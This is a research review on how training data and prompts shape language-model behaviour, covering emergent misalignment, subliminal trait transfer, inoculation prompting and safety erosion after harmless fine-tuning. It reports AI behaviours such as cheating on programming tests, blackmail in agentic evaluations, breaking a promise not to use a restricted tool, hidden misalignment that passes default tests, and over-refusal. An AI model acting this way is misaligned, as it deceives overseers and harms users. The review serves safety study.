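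Even so, a model can repeat an explanation without using it to interpret later training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on programming tests as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. After reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, however, it became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without the documents. It should have stayed well behaved outside the tests if it had connected its cheating with the harmless explanation. A short prompt with a similar message during reinforcement learning did prevent the misalignment.

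Other documents, which linked cheating with particular ethical views, did shape what the model learned later. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one. A link between cream cheese and affordability is new to a model, whereas pretraining has already linked cheating with bad character. Explanations may therefore be least reliable when they contradict what the model learned earlier.

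### Telling one motive from another

A model that behaves well because it values honesty and one that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward honesty can give identical answers. Højmark and colleagues separate the two by changing what the model believes about the grader. They train one copy on documents in which graders reward a certain feature and the company's leaders want the opposite. A second copy gets documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

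gap = rate of the feature in the first copy − rate of the feature in the second copy

If the copies show the feature 80% and 20% of the time, the gap is 60 points, and the model is following the grader. The gap is negative if the model follows the leaders instead, and zero if it ignores both. To check the method, the researchers used SFT to train three copies of an open OpenAI model, one to defer to the user, one to the grader and one to the leaders. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right authority each time.

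They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. Whether a late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether its documents described graders that reward honesty or ones that reward finishing the task. This made much less difference to an early version's behaviour.

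## What do demonstrations teach that nobody intended?

Demonstrations written to make a model helpful can also set its political stances and, if another model wrote them, pass on that model's habits. A narrow set of bad demonstrations can cause bad behaviour on unrelated subjects, and so can a set in which every answer is good. Deleting the examples that seem responsible often doesn't fix the problem. Replacing them with better ones has worked more reliably, but the developer has to know which situations to cover.

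### Stances from ordinary instruction data

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures when a model picks up its stances on disputed subjects. It uses 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. The model answers each question five times, and GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports, opposes or is neutral on the topic. The model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities over the topic's questions. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements and found 92% agreement.

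They then calculated two quantities for each stance:

drift magnitude = probability at the end of training − probability at the start

drift time = steps taken to come close to the highest or lowest probability / total steps

If support for immigration rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and comes close to its peak after 100 of 1,000 steps, the drift magnitude is 0.3 and the drift time is 0.1.

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on either WildChat or Alpaca. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral and 67% of Alpaca's are supportive. Nobody designed either dataset to teach opinions. Bhatia and colleagues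 attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A developer who keeps the WildChat prompts but replaces the answers, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3, may therefore get a model with different stances.

Preference training on two popular datasets changed the stances less than SFT did. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal. Most were around 0.1, but one method raised support on climate change by 0.27, which isn't small compared with the effect of SFT. They suggest that preference training usually has little effect because the better and worse responses in these datasets mostly take the same side and differ in style. To test this, they made 9,453 pairs in which one response supports a position and the other opposes it. When the supportive response was preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53. PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, left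 support unchanged because it penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version.

### Replacing a teacher's answers and deleting them

If SFT gives a model an unwanted trait, a developer might try to delete the demonstrations that show it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that this often works surprisingly poorly. The team compared Gemini models trained only with SFT to the production versions, then studied three traits: date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that the year is 2026 when it summarises a recent document; blackmail in a modified version of the agentic misalignment evaluation; and negative emotion when a user keeps telling the model it is wrong.

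The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and paired them with the original answers or with new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. They then fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. Date confusion and blackmail persisted after training on Gemini's answers but not on the others. Since the prompts and the base model were the same each time, the answers must have made the difference. Negative emotion fell after training on the Olmo prompts with any of the answer sets, so it seems to depend more on the prompts in Gemini's own training data.

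Next, the team looked for the answers responsible. For date confusion, it picked out the 734 prompts for which either the Gemini or the Olmo answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, it picked out 540 prompts for which either answer involved role-play. Both traits followed the same pattern:

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo data | Present |
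| Olmo data | Gemini | Absent |
| None, prompts deleted | Gemini | Present |

Replacing Gemini's answers on 5% to 7% of the prompts removed the trait, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. The replacement answers give the model another way to treat dates or role-play. After deletion, it has no guidance on how to treat them and apparently generalizes from the rest of Gemini's answers.

The blackmail result is harder to interpret than the one for dates. Almost every replacement the team tried affected the blackmail score, including Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset. Olmo itself rarely noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so its low score probably reflects limited ability as well as good conduct. The team published the work as an informal update and still doesn't know which features of the answers pass on the traits.

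### Hidden hints, or a whole character?

The experiment shows that pretraining did not make the two traits permanent, since other teachers' answers removed them, and that the prompts alone did not cause them. One remaining possibility is that many answers show a trait too mildly for a filter to detect, and the model generalises from these to stronger forms.

Another possible explanation, proposed in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), is that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. This resembles the Bayesian account of prompting, with characters as the possible sources of the text. An answer about cooking could then be weak evidence for a character who also doubts the date. Even if a developer deletes every answer that mentions a date, the model could still learn that doubt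 from thousands of other answers by the same character.

When Google DeepMind's team mixed Gemini and Olmo answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, which is mild evidence for this account. But the three traits responded differently to the same changes, which doesn't fit a simple version in which the model learns one general quality of being Gemini.

A third explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from text unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. A teacher model is told in its system prompt that it loves cats, and it then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards anything except numbers and separators. A student, usually a copy of the same model without the system prompt, trains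 on 10,000 of these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers can carry a love of cats. The system prompt shifts the teacher's internal activations in a fairly constant direction:

v = average of (activations with the cat prompt − activations with a neutral prompt)

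Adding the vector v to the model's activations makes it favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. The student can match those numbers better by learning the same shift, which makes it favour cats too. When the researchers removed v from the teacher's activations while it wrote the lists, almost none of the preference passed to the student. In a different model, the direction that favours cats affects the numbers differently, which explains why the trait rarely passes between unrelated models.

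This makes subliminal learning an unlikely explanation for Gemini's traits, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The students also showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail, so they did not simply copy their teachers' scores.

Subliminal learning may also matter less in practice than it first seemed. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, it depended on the rank of the LoRA matrices and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank training. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in up to 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only about 13% with no system prompt, against a baseline of 9%. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through a service whose method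 OpenAI has not disclosed.

### Why filters miss a trait

Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tested what happens when a filter does find a trace of a hidden trait. They told a teacher model that it loved snails, had it write number lists, and banned whichever digit it overused compared with a neutral teacher. Across two models, 16 traits and six kinds of list, another digit became overused instead in 102 of 192 cases, but this never happened with neutral teachers. When they banned all digits, the teacher wrote "Snail". When they banned the name, it wrote fragments such as "snai", and when they banned the first three letters, it used words that began with "sn".

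The widest ban still cut what a student learned to a quarter, even though the teacher's lists remained almost as distinctive as before. Kim and Choi also identified a small group of components that write the trait into the text. Changing their activity while the teacher wrote ordinary numbers halved the transfer, while changing the same number of randomly chosen components had no detectable effect.

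*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) ran a more realistic test, using agents that run commands on a computer. Student models learned from a teacher model that preferred destructive actions, after a keyword filter had removed the obvious examples of such actions. A second filter, using a language model, found only one more bad example among 1,200. Removing it did not reduce the transfer, which averaged 42% over three training runs, compared with 36% before. Individual runs varied so much that the rise is probably due to chance.

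### Narrow bad examples, broad bad behaviour

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on visibly bad demonstrations also misbehaves in ways the demonstrations never showed. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025. They fine-tuned models on conversations in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The models then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

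One explanation is that the model infers a malicious character from the code, much as the persona selection model suggests. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that this explanation leaves out how strongly the effect depends on the training data. Before training on bad examples, they recorded a model's activations for the training prompts and for 822 test prompts. They measured how far each test prompt was from the training data as

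distance = 1 − cos(a, c)

where a is the activation for the test prompt and c is the average for the training prompts. After training, the model gave its worst answers to the test prompts closest to the training data. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73.

They report the correlation from the internal layer that gave the best one, which somewhat overstates the result, though many other layers showed the same pattern. Their other evidence supports the same conclusion. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, roughly halved the misalignment, even though the content stayed the same. If all bad data produced the same evil character, the format should matter much less. A weaker version of the persona account, in which the model learns a character that appears only in some contexts, could still be right.

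### Good examples, bad behaviour elsewhere

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, found that models can carry advice from a situation where it is sensible into one where it could do harm. For example, telling researchers to keep and share their data is sensible because it lets others check their results, but giving the same advice to a company with a mobile app could violate its users' privacy.

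They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen assistants on 1,000 examples from one of three subjects, after removing the few examples that a judge model considered misaligned. They then asked questions about a related subject in which the same behaviour would be wrong:

| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 1–3% | 29–51% |
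| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' private data | 0–2% | 12–31% |
| Factual accounts of animals' or soldiers' dangerous acts | People's physical safety | 6–26% | 17–31% |

The ranges cover the four models. The damage was mostly limited to the matching subject, and the models did well on a standard test for emergent misalignment, so a developer who ran only general safety tests would probably miss the problem.

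Bakman and colleagues wrote the test questions to resemble the training prompts, which made the error more likely. Rewording the questions reduced the error but did not eliminate it. They also found a milder case in Dolly, an existing instruction dataset that includes questions such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. After training on 391 examples of this kind, models were more willing to say which group of job applicants to avoid. As with the refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon, the examples fit a broader rule than their writers intended.

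### Can a prompt have the same effect?

Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that harmful examples in a prompt can also cause emergent misalignment, with no change to the weights. They attributed this to a conflict between safety and following the context. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested which part of the context matters. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it questions mostly about other topics. About 30% of its new answers were misaligned when the advice appeared as the assistant's answers in a series of demonstrations, compared with fewer than 1% when the same advice appeared as documents to consult. When a user felt isolated after moving abroad, the model with the demonstrations in its prompt recommended cutting off the user's existing social support.

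The documents had a similar effect once the prompt told Gemini to continue in their style. That instruction raised the rate from zero to 68%, but it did no harm when the documents were safe. So the effect required both a bad example and some indication that it was behaviour to continue, as we would expect from the Bayesian account of prompting.

Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. All of these models were finished assistants, so we can't tell from these results how easily the same examples would affect a base model.

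Harmless facts can also change a model's character. Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct questions and answers containing innocuous details about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace. After about six examples, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. As the number of examples grew, its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. Bigelow and colleagues' formula for the effect of examples fitted the change well. GPT-4.1 also adopted the identity, but its answers to the unrelated questions worsened much less.

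The method failed with lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, even with 90 examples. In earlier research, fine-tuning on the same lists had produced odd generalisation. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can bring out only a character that the model learned well in pretraining.

Prompting and fine-tuning also seem to spread bad behaviour differently. When Li, Dai and colleagues trained on insecure code, the harmfulness of new answers fell with distance from the training data. When they instead put eight evil answers in the prompt, harmfulness did not fall with distance and, if anything, rose. The effect of a bad prompt therefore may not reliably predict the effect of fine-tuning on similar material.

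### Better examples and diluted data

The Gemini experiments suggest changing the teacher for the prompts that teach the unwanted trait. But Google DeepMind's team found those prompts partly by guesswork and retrained the model to test each guess. A new teacher may also pass on unwanted traits of its own, and training on another model's responses can make the model less capable.

Adding demonstrations for the vulnerable situation can also work. In Bakman and colleagues' privacy experiment, mixing 50 good answers about users' data into the 1,000 training examples returned misalignment to its original level. Adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, and neither did Bianchi and colleagues' safety data. Good examples in the prompt nearly eliminated the problem in most cases without retraining. Here again, the developer has to know which situation is vulnerable.

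Prompts are less effective against a trait that training has strongly established. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the facts about Hitler, then put ordinary assistant answers in its prompt. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two epochs of training, but only 14% after five.

Diluting bad data with ordinary data can hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful, harmless conversations. On the usual test questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when a system prompt asked for each answer as a Python string, as in the insecure code, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time.

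The bad behaviour had become tied to prompts that looked like programming tasks. In another experiment, one in five training recipes was for a poisonous fish dish, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered ordinary questions well, but 9% of its suggestions for a boring fishing trip were misaligned. Training on the insecure code first and good conversations afterwards worked better than mixing the two. After 10,000 good conversations, the rate of misaligned answers with the programming prompt was only 0.4%, but still about ten times the rate without it.

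### Giving the bad behaviour an excuse

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad demonstrations but adds an instruction that would explain them. During training on insecure code, for example, the system prompt might be "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which the developer removes before release. The method is roughly the reverse of context distillation, which trains a model to keep a prompt's effect after the prompt is removed.

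This can work probably because SFT pushes the weights less for tokens the model already predicts with high probability. If the instruction raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.8, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The model has less to learn, and part of what it does learn is tied to the instruction.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a paper on instructing models to misbehave during training, tested the idea on demonstrations that were both playful and brief. A developer who wants only the playfulness can add a request for brevity to the training prompts. In the test, the model kept almost all of the playfulness and showed almost none of the brevity once the request was removed.

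The unwanted behaviour can still come back. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that models inoculated against insecure code behaved well by default but became misaligned again when told they were evil, and to some extent when told they wrote insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could bring out misaligned answers.

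Training on one dataset leads GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler in 31% of answers when a prompt asks for a certain format. The researchers added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. When given the training instruction again, they did so almost every time. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the identity back in many runs.

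Inoculation left less of this hidden behaviour when GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained it to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When they gave the instruction again after training, 12% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 22% after training on another model's false answers. Prompts with similar wording but a harmless meaning had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. Including written reasoning in the demonstrations also helped. Neither change removed the problem, and training on the model's own answers did not help much in a related experiment with Qwen3-32B. Developers who use inoculation should therefore test the finished model with prompts that resemble the training instruction, because most of the models that called themselves Hitler would have passed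 a test without a system prompt.

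## How long does the taught behaviour last?

A prompted behaviour can fade as a conversation grows long, even while the prompt is still in the context. Training makes the behaviour carry over to every new conversation, but later training can erase it, even when the new data are harmless.

### Fading within a conversation

Most measurements of fading concern instructions given to finished assistants, not demonstrations given to base models. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models an instruction about style or format in the first message, such as a request that every response be snarky, and continued each conversation for 50 turns. The instructions came from real conversations. Between the first turn and the last, the share of answers that followed the instruction fell by 26% on average, and by no more than 12% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The average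 fall was 38% when the models had three instructions from the start, and 63% when the user added the three one at a time.

When the user replaced the instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to about its starting level, then often declined faster than before. The models could still follow instructions late in a conversation, but older instructions had less influence.

Over shorter conversations, *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) found almost no fading on average. Seven recent models kept to a rule and completed the task in 90.9% of cases at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, although Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged only 62.4%. The study also split each conversation into two copies, asking the model to do the next task in one and to state the rule in the other. In 88.6% of the cases where the model broke the rule in the first copy, it could still state the rule in the second.

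Attention may explain how a model can remember a rule without following it. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) added up a model's attention to its system prompt while writing. The total stayed nearly constant within each turn but dropped from one turn to the next. The drop coincided with the drift in behaviour but may not have caused it.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tried increasing attention to the system prompt. A small Qwen assistant had instructions to answer only in French, while the user kept asking in English for the next chapter of a story. The assistant kept to French for all eight turns in 78% of conversations without the extra attention, and in 84% to 91% with it. With 32 conversations per setting, the difference could be due to chance.

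A base model steered by demonstrations may behave somewhat differently, because its own earlier answers also act as demonstrations. Good answers should help sustain the behaviour, and a lapse makes further lapses more likely.

Training does not fully prevent fading either. *DIAL* (2026) describes a small trained addition that controls how strongly the model shows a chosen trait. Its effect weakened over ten turns, probably because the training data contained only single answers. When one to four unrelated turns were added before half of the training requests, the score stayed at 1.33 or above throughout, compared with 0.75 at the tenth turn without them. Examples in the context can also weaken trained refusals, and *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that a long exchange with a persistent adversarial user can do the same.

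### Harmless training can erase alignment

Even training on school mathematics can make a model less safe. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, found that after 3,000 steps of this training, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave harmful responses to 21.5% of the prompts in one jailbreak test, up from 10.5%.

De la Fuente and Conmy tested whether harmless SFT could also undo training against agentic misalignment. They took the two Qwen3-32B models that Li and colleagues had released, one trained with SFT alone and the other with documents before SFT. They trained both further on ordinary prompts with answers written by Qwen itself, then measured

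share of the gain lost = (misconduct after later training − misconduct before it) / (misconduct of the original model − misconduct before later training)

At its worst point, the model with SFT alone had lost 88% of the gain, while the model trained on documents before SFT had lost 39%. If the original training had reduced misconduct from 45% to 10%, for example, these losses would raise it to about 41% and 24%. Scores on difficult science questions rose during the same training, so a developer who checked only the models' abilities would have seen an improvement. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

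The timing of harmless data also matters. Misconduct stayed low when de la Fuente and Conmy mixed Qwen's own answers into the alignment data from the start. In a separate run that added such answers only afterwards, misconduct averaged 41%, about the same as in the original Qwen model. The alignment examples pull the weights towards the taught behaviour only while they are in the training data, so nothing in the loss maintains that behaviour during a later stage without them.

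De la Fuente and Conmy also report that mixing in on-model data helped the behaviour survive a later stage of harmless training, although the effect depended on which ordinary prompts they used. The behaviour lasted about equally well whether they taught it with LoRA or full fine-tuning. Continuing to train the same LoRA matrices erased more of it than adding new ones or training all the weights.

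### Refusals depend on the first few tokens

Safety training mainly changes the opening of an answer, where the predictions of base models and assistants differ most. The probability of a safe answer is roughly

p(safe) = p(refusal opening) × p(safe | refusal opening) + p(other opening) × p(safe | other opening)

Suppose a model opens with a refusal on 95% of harmful requests, and its answer is always safe when it does. When it opens any other way, its answer is safe only 10% of the time. Overall, 95.5% of its answers to harmful requests are safe. If later training reduces refusal openings to 60%, the share of safe answers falls to 64%, even though the chance of a safe answer after each kind of opening is unchanged. Training on ordinary instruction data could make refusal openings less common because nearly all the answers in it begin by doing what the user asked.

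Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, developed a mathematical account of how SFT changes the probability of a safe answer, a. For a single token, and in its simplest form,

change in a ∝ a(1 − a) × (rebound + drive)

rebound = −a × Σ sᵢ² + (1 − a) × Σ uᵢ²

drive = Σ (sᵢ − uᵢ) × dᵢ

Here sᵢ is the probability of token i in answers that turn out to be safe, uᵢ is its probability in answers that turn out to be unsafe, and dᵢ is its probability in the new demonstrations. The drive is positive if the demonstrations resemble safe answers, negative if they resemble unsafe ones, and small if they resemble neither.

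The rebound depends on how varied the model's answers are. Suppose a is 0.9 and unsafe answers have ten equally likely openings, so Σ uᵢ² is 0.1. If every safe answer starts with the same token, Σ sᵢ² is 1 and the rebound is −0.89. If safe answers also have ten equally likely openings, the rebound is only −0.08. SFT lowers the scores of tokens outside the demonstration in proportion to their current probability, so it lowers the score of a single stock opening more than that of any one of ten varied openings. The simple formula assumes that training on one prompt affects other prompts as much as the one trained on, while the full version accounts for how similar the prompts are.

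To test these predictions, Huang and colleagues gave base models basic instruction training, then safety training on four datasets that ranged from one fixed refusal template to answers in many styles. They then trained the models on harmless Alpaca data, and those with narrower safety data lost their safety faster. Varied refusals may therefore help safety last through later training, and Kim and Kim found that they also reduce false refusals.

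In another test, the second stage used unsafe answers instead. Safety quickly fell to its starting level, however long the safety training had lasted. Misaligned models recovered just as quickly when trained on good answers. But the longer the earlier training had lasted, the faster a model relearned the same behaviour, even when its score had returned to the starting level. This applies to bad behaviour too, so a model that no longer seems misaligned may need only a few steps of bad training to become misaligned again. The experiments match the theory's predictions, but Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size.

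### Reinforcement learning after SFT

A developer also needs to know whether reinforcement learning (RL) preserves what SFT taught. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had general SFT, mostly on harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. The other three first trained on documents about Claude's constitution. Of these, one then had the same general SFT, another had SFT aimed at harmlessness, and the third had SFT on questions about Claude's values. All four then had RL on tasks that target harmlessness.

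The versions that started out better aligned kept their lead throughout the RL run, which added to their earlier gains. They showed less misconduct and more actively admirable behaviour, both on the agentic misalignment evaluation and in a broader automated assessment.

However, the RL in this experiment rewarded the same kind of behaviour the earlier training taught. RL on coding or mathematics could be a harder test, because a model can sometimes earn more reward by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage it. Olmo 3 Instruct became less safe during the DPO and RL that followed SFT.

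### Changing the training objective

A developer can also try to protect safety by changing the loss. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six training methods on harmless tasks. Besides SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, they tested conditional fine-tuning, which labels the kind of answer wanted with a special token, and KL-regularised fine-tuning, which penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions. The sixth method, ORPO, adds a comparison of better and worse responses to the SFT loss:

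L = L_SFT − λ log σ(log p(better | x) − log p(worse | x))

where σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the comparison.

Vennemeyer and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was about equally vulnerable to jailbreaks whichever method they used to train it, as long as the training data was no more than 50,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens and above, the results differed by method, and vulnerability rose fastest in the models trained with SFT and DPO. After 800,000 tokens of school mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time against the model trained with ORPO and 9.3% against the one trained with inoculation prompting. But the ORPO model solved only 60.0% of the mathematics problems, while the inoculation prompting model solved 73.5%.

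The averages across all amounts of training show much smaller differences:

| Method | Jailbreak success after mathematics | After engineering | After law | After cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
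| KL-regularised | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

Most of these differences are within the margin of error, and SFT did better than KL regularisation after mathematics. ORPO and DPO were also trained with extra information, because their training pairs included unsafe responses marked as worse.

The methods differed more clearly on questions about narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic traits. With 400,000 tokens or more, models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting agreed with such traits more often than before. ORPO and KL regularisation caused no significant change.

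### Replaying or adding safety examples

Mixing the original safety data into later training is a more direct remedy, but most developers do not release that data. Fang and colleagues had each model recreate it. The model wrote safety-related requests and answered them, then a program removed duplicates, irrelevant requests and text with unusually high or low perplexity. Another model found unsafe answers, which the researchers replaced with safer versions. In their main tests, these examples made up 10% of the data for further training.

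The table shows the average rate of harmful responses after training on five harmless tasks, with different safety data mixed in. BeaverTails and Aegis are public safety datasets.

| Model | None | BeaverTails | Aegis | Model's own, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.0% | 14.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.3% | 31.6% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.4% | 42.2% | 11.8% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5% | 43.4% | 12.8% | 13.7% |

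The recreated examples worked about as well as the originals for OLMo 2, whose safety data are public. Accuracy on the new tasks usually changed little.

Replay alone was not enough for Llama. Its harmful rate was 5.9% when training replayed its unrevised answers, and removing the unsafe answers lowered the rate only to 5.0%. Nearly all the improvement came from correcting the unsafe answers. More replay was not always better. On one jailbreak test after mathematics training, raising the share of replay from 10% to 30% increased Llama's harmful rate from 0.9% to 8.1%.

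Some of the corrections may cause false refusals, which Fang and colleagues did not measure. For example, they treat as a failure an answer in which Llama agrees to describe a murder scene for a crime novel.

If safety examples are scarce, it helps to choose them carefully. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, added examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety set to 20,000 Alpaca examples and trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model. They compared random choices with refusals of harmful requests spread evenly across types of harm. A reward model scored the harmfulness of the trained model's answers from 0 to 4:

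| Safety examples added | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Selecting the examples helped most when there were 100 to 250 of them and made little difference with 1,000. Adding too many safety examples also made the model refuse harmless requests, which gives developers a reason besides cost to prefer a small, well-chosen set.
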